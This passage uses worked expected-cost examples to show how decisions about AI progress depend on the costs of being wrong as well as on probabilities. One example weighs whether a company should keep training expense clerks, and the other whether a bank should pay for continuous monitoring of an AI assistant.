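A decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the probability. Suppose a company trains its own clerks to process expenses claims and has to decide now whether to close the training programme. It estimates a 67% chance that AI will be able to do the work by the end of 2028. If it closes the programme and AI isn't ready, it will pay $3 million for temporary staff. If it keeps the programme and AI is ready, it will have wasted $0.5 million.

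Closing the programme has an expected cost of 0.33 × $3 million, or about $1 million, compared with 0.67 × $0.5 million, or about $0.34 million, for keeping it. The company should keep training clerks, even though it expects AI to be able to replace them. Closing would be cheaper only if the probability were above 3/3.5, or 86%, which is above the top of the estimate's range. The real probability is also probably below 67%, because completing 80% of a benchmark isn't the same as processing this company's claims.

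Unequal costs can also justify preparing for progress that will probably not happen. Suppose a bank tests an AI assistant once, before staff start to use it. If assistants begin to learn on the job, their behaviour may change after the test. Continuous monitoring would cost $200,000 and prevent a $2 million loss if such assistants arrive by the end of 2028, so it is worth buying if the probability that they arrive by then is above 10%. The estimate of 25% is well above that, and the bottom of the range, 12%, is just above it.

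If the monitoring cost $500,000, it would be worth buying only if the probability were above 25%, which is in the middle of the range. Arguing about the estimate wouldn't settle the decision, so the bank would do better to pay for a small trial first.
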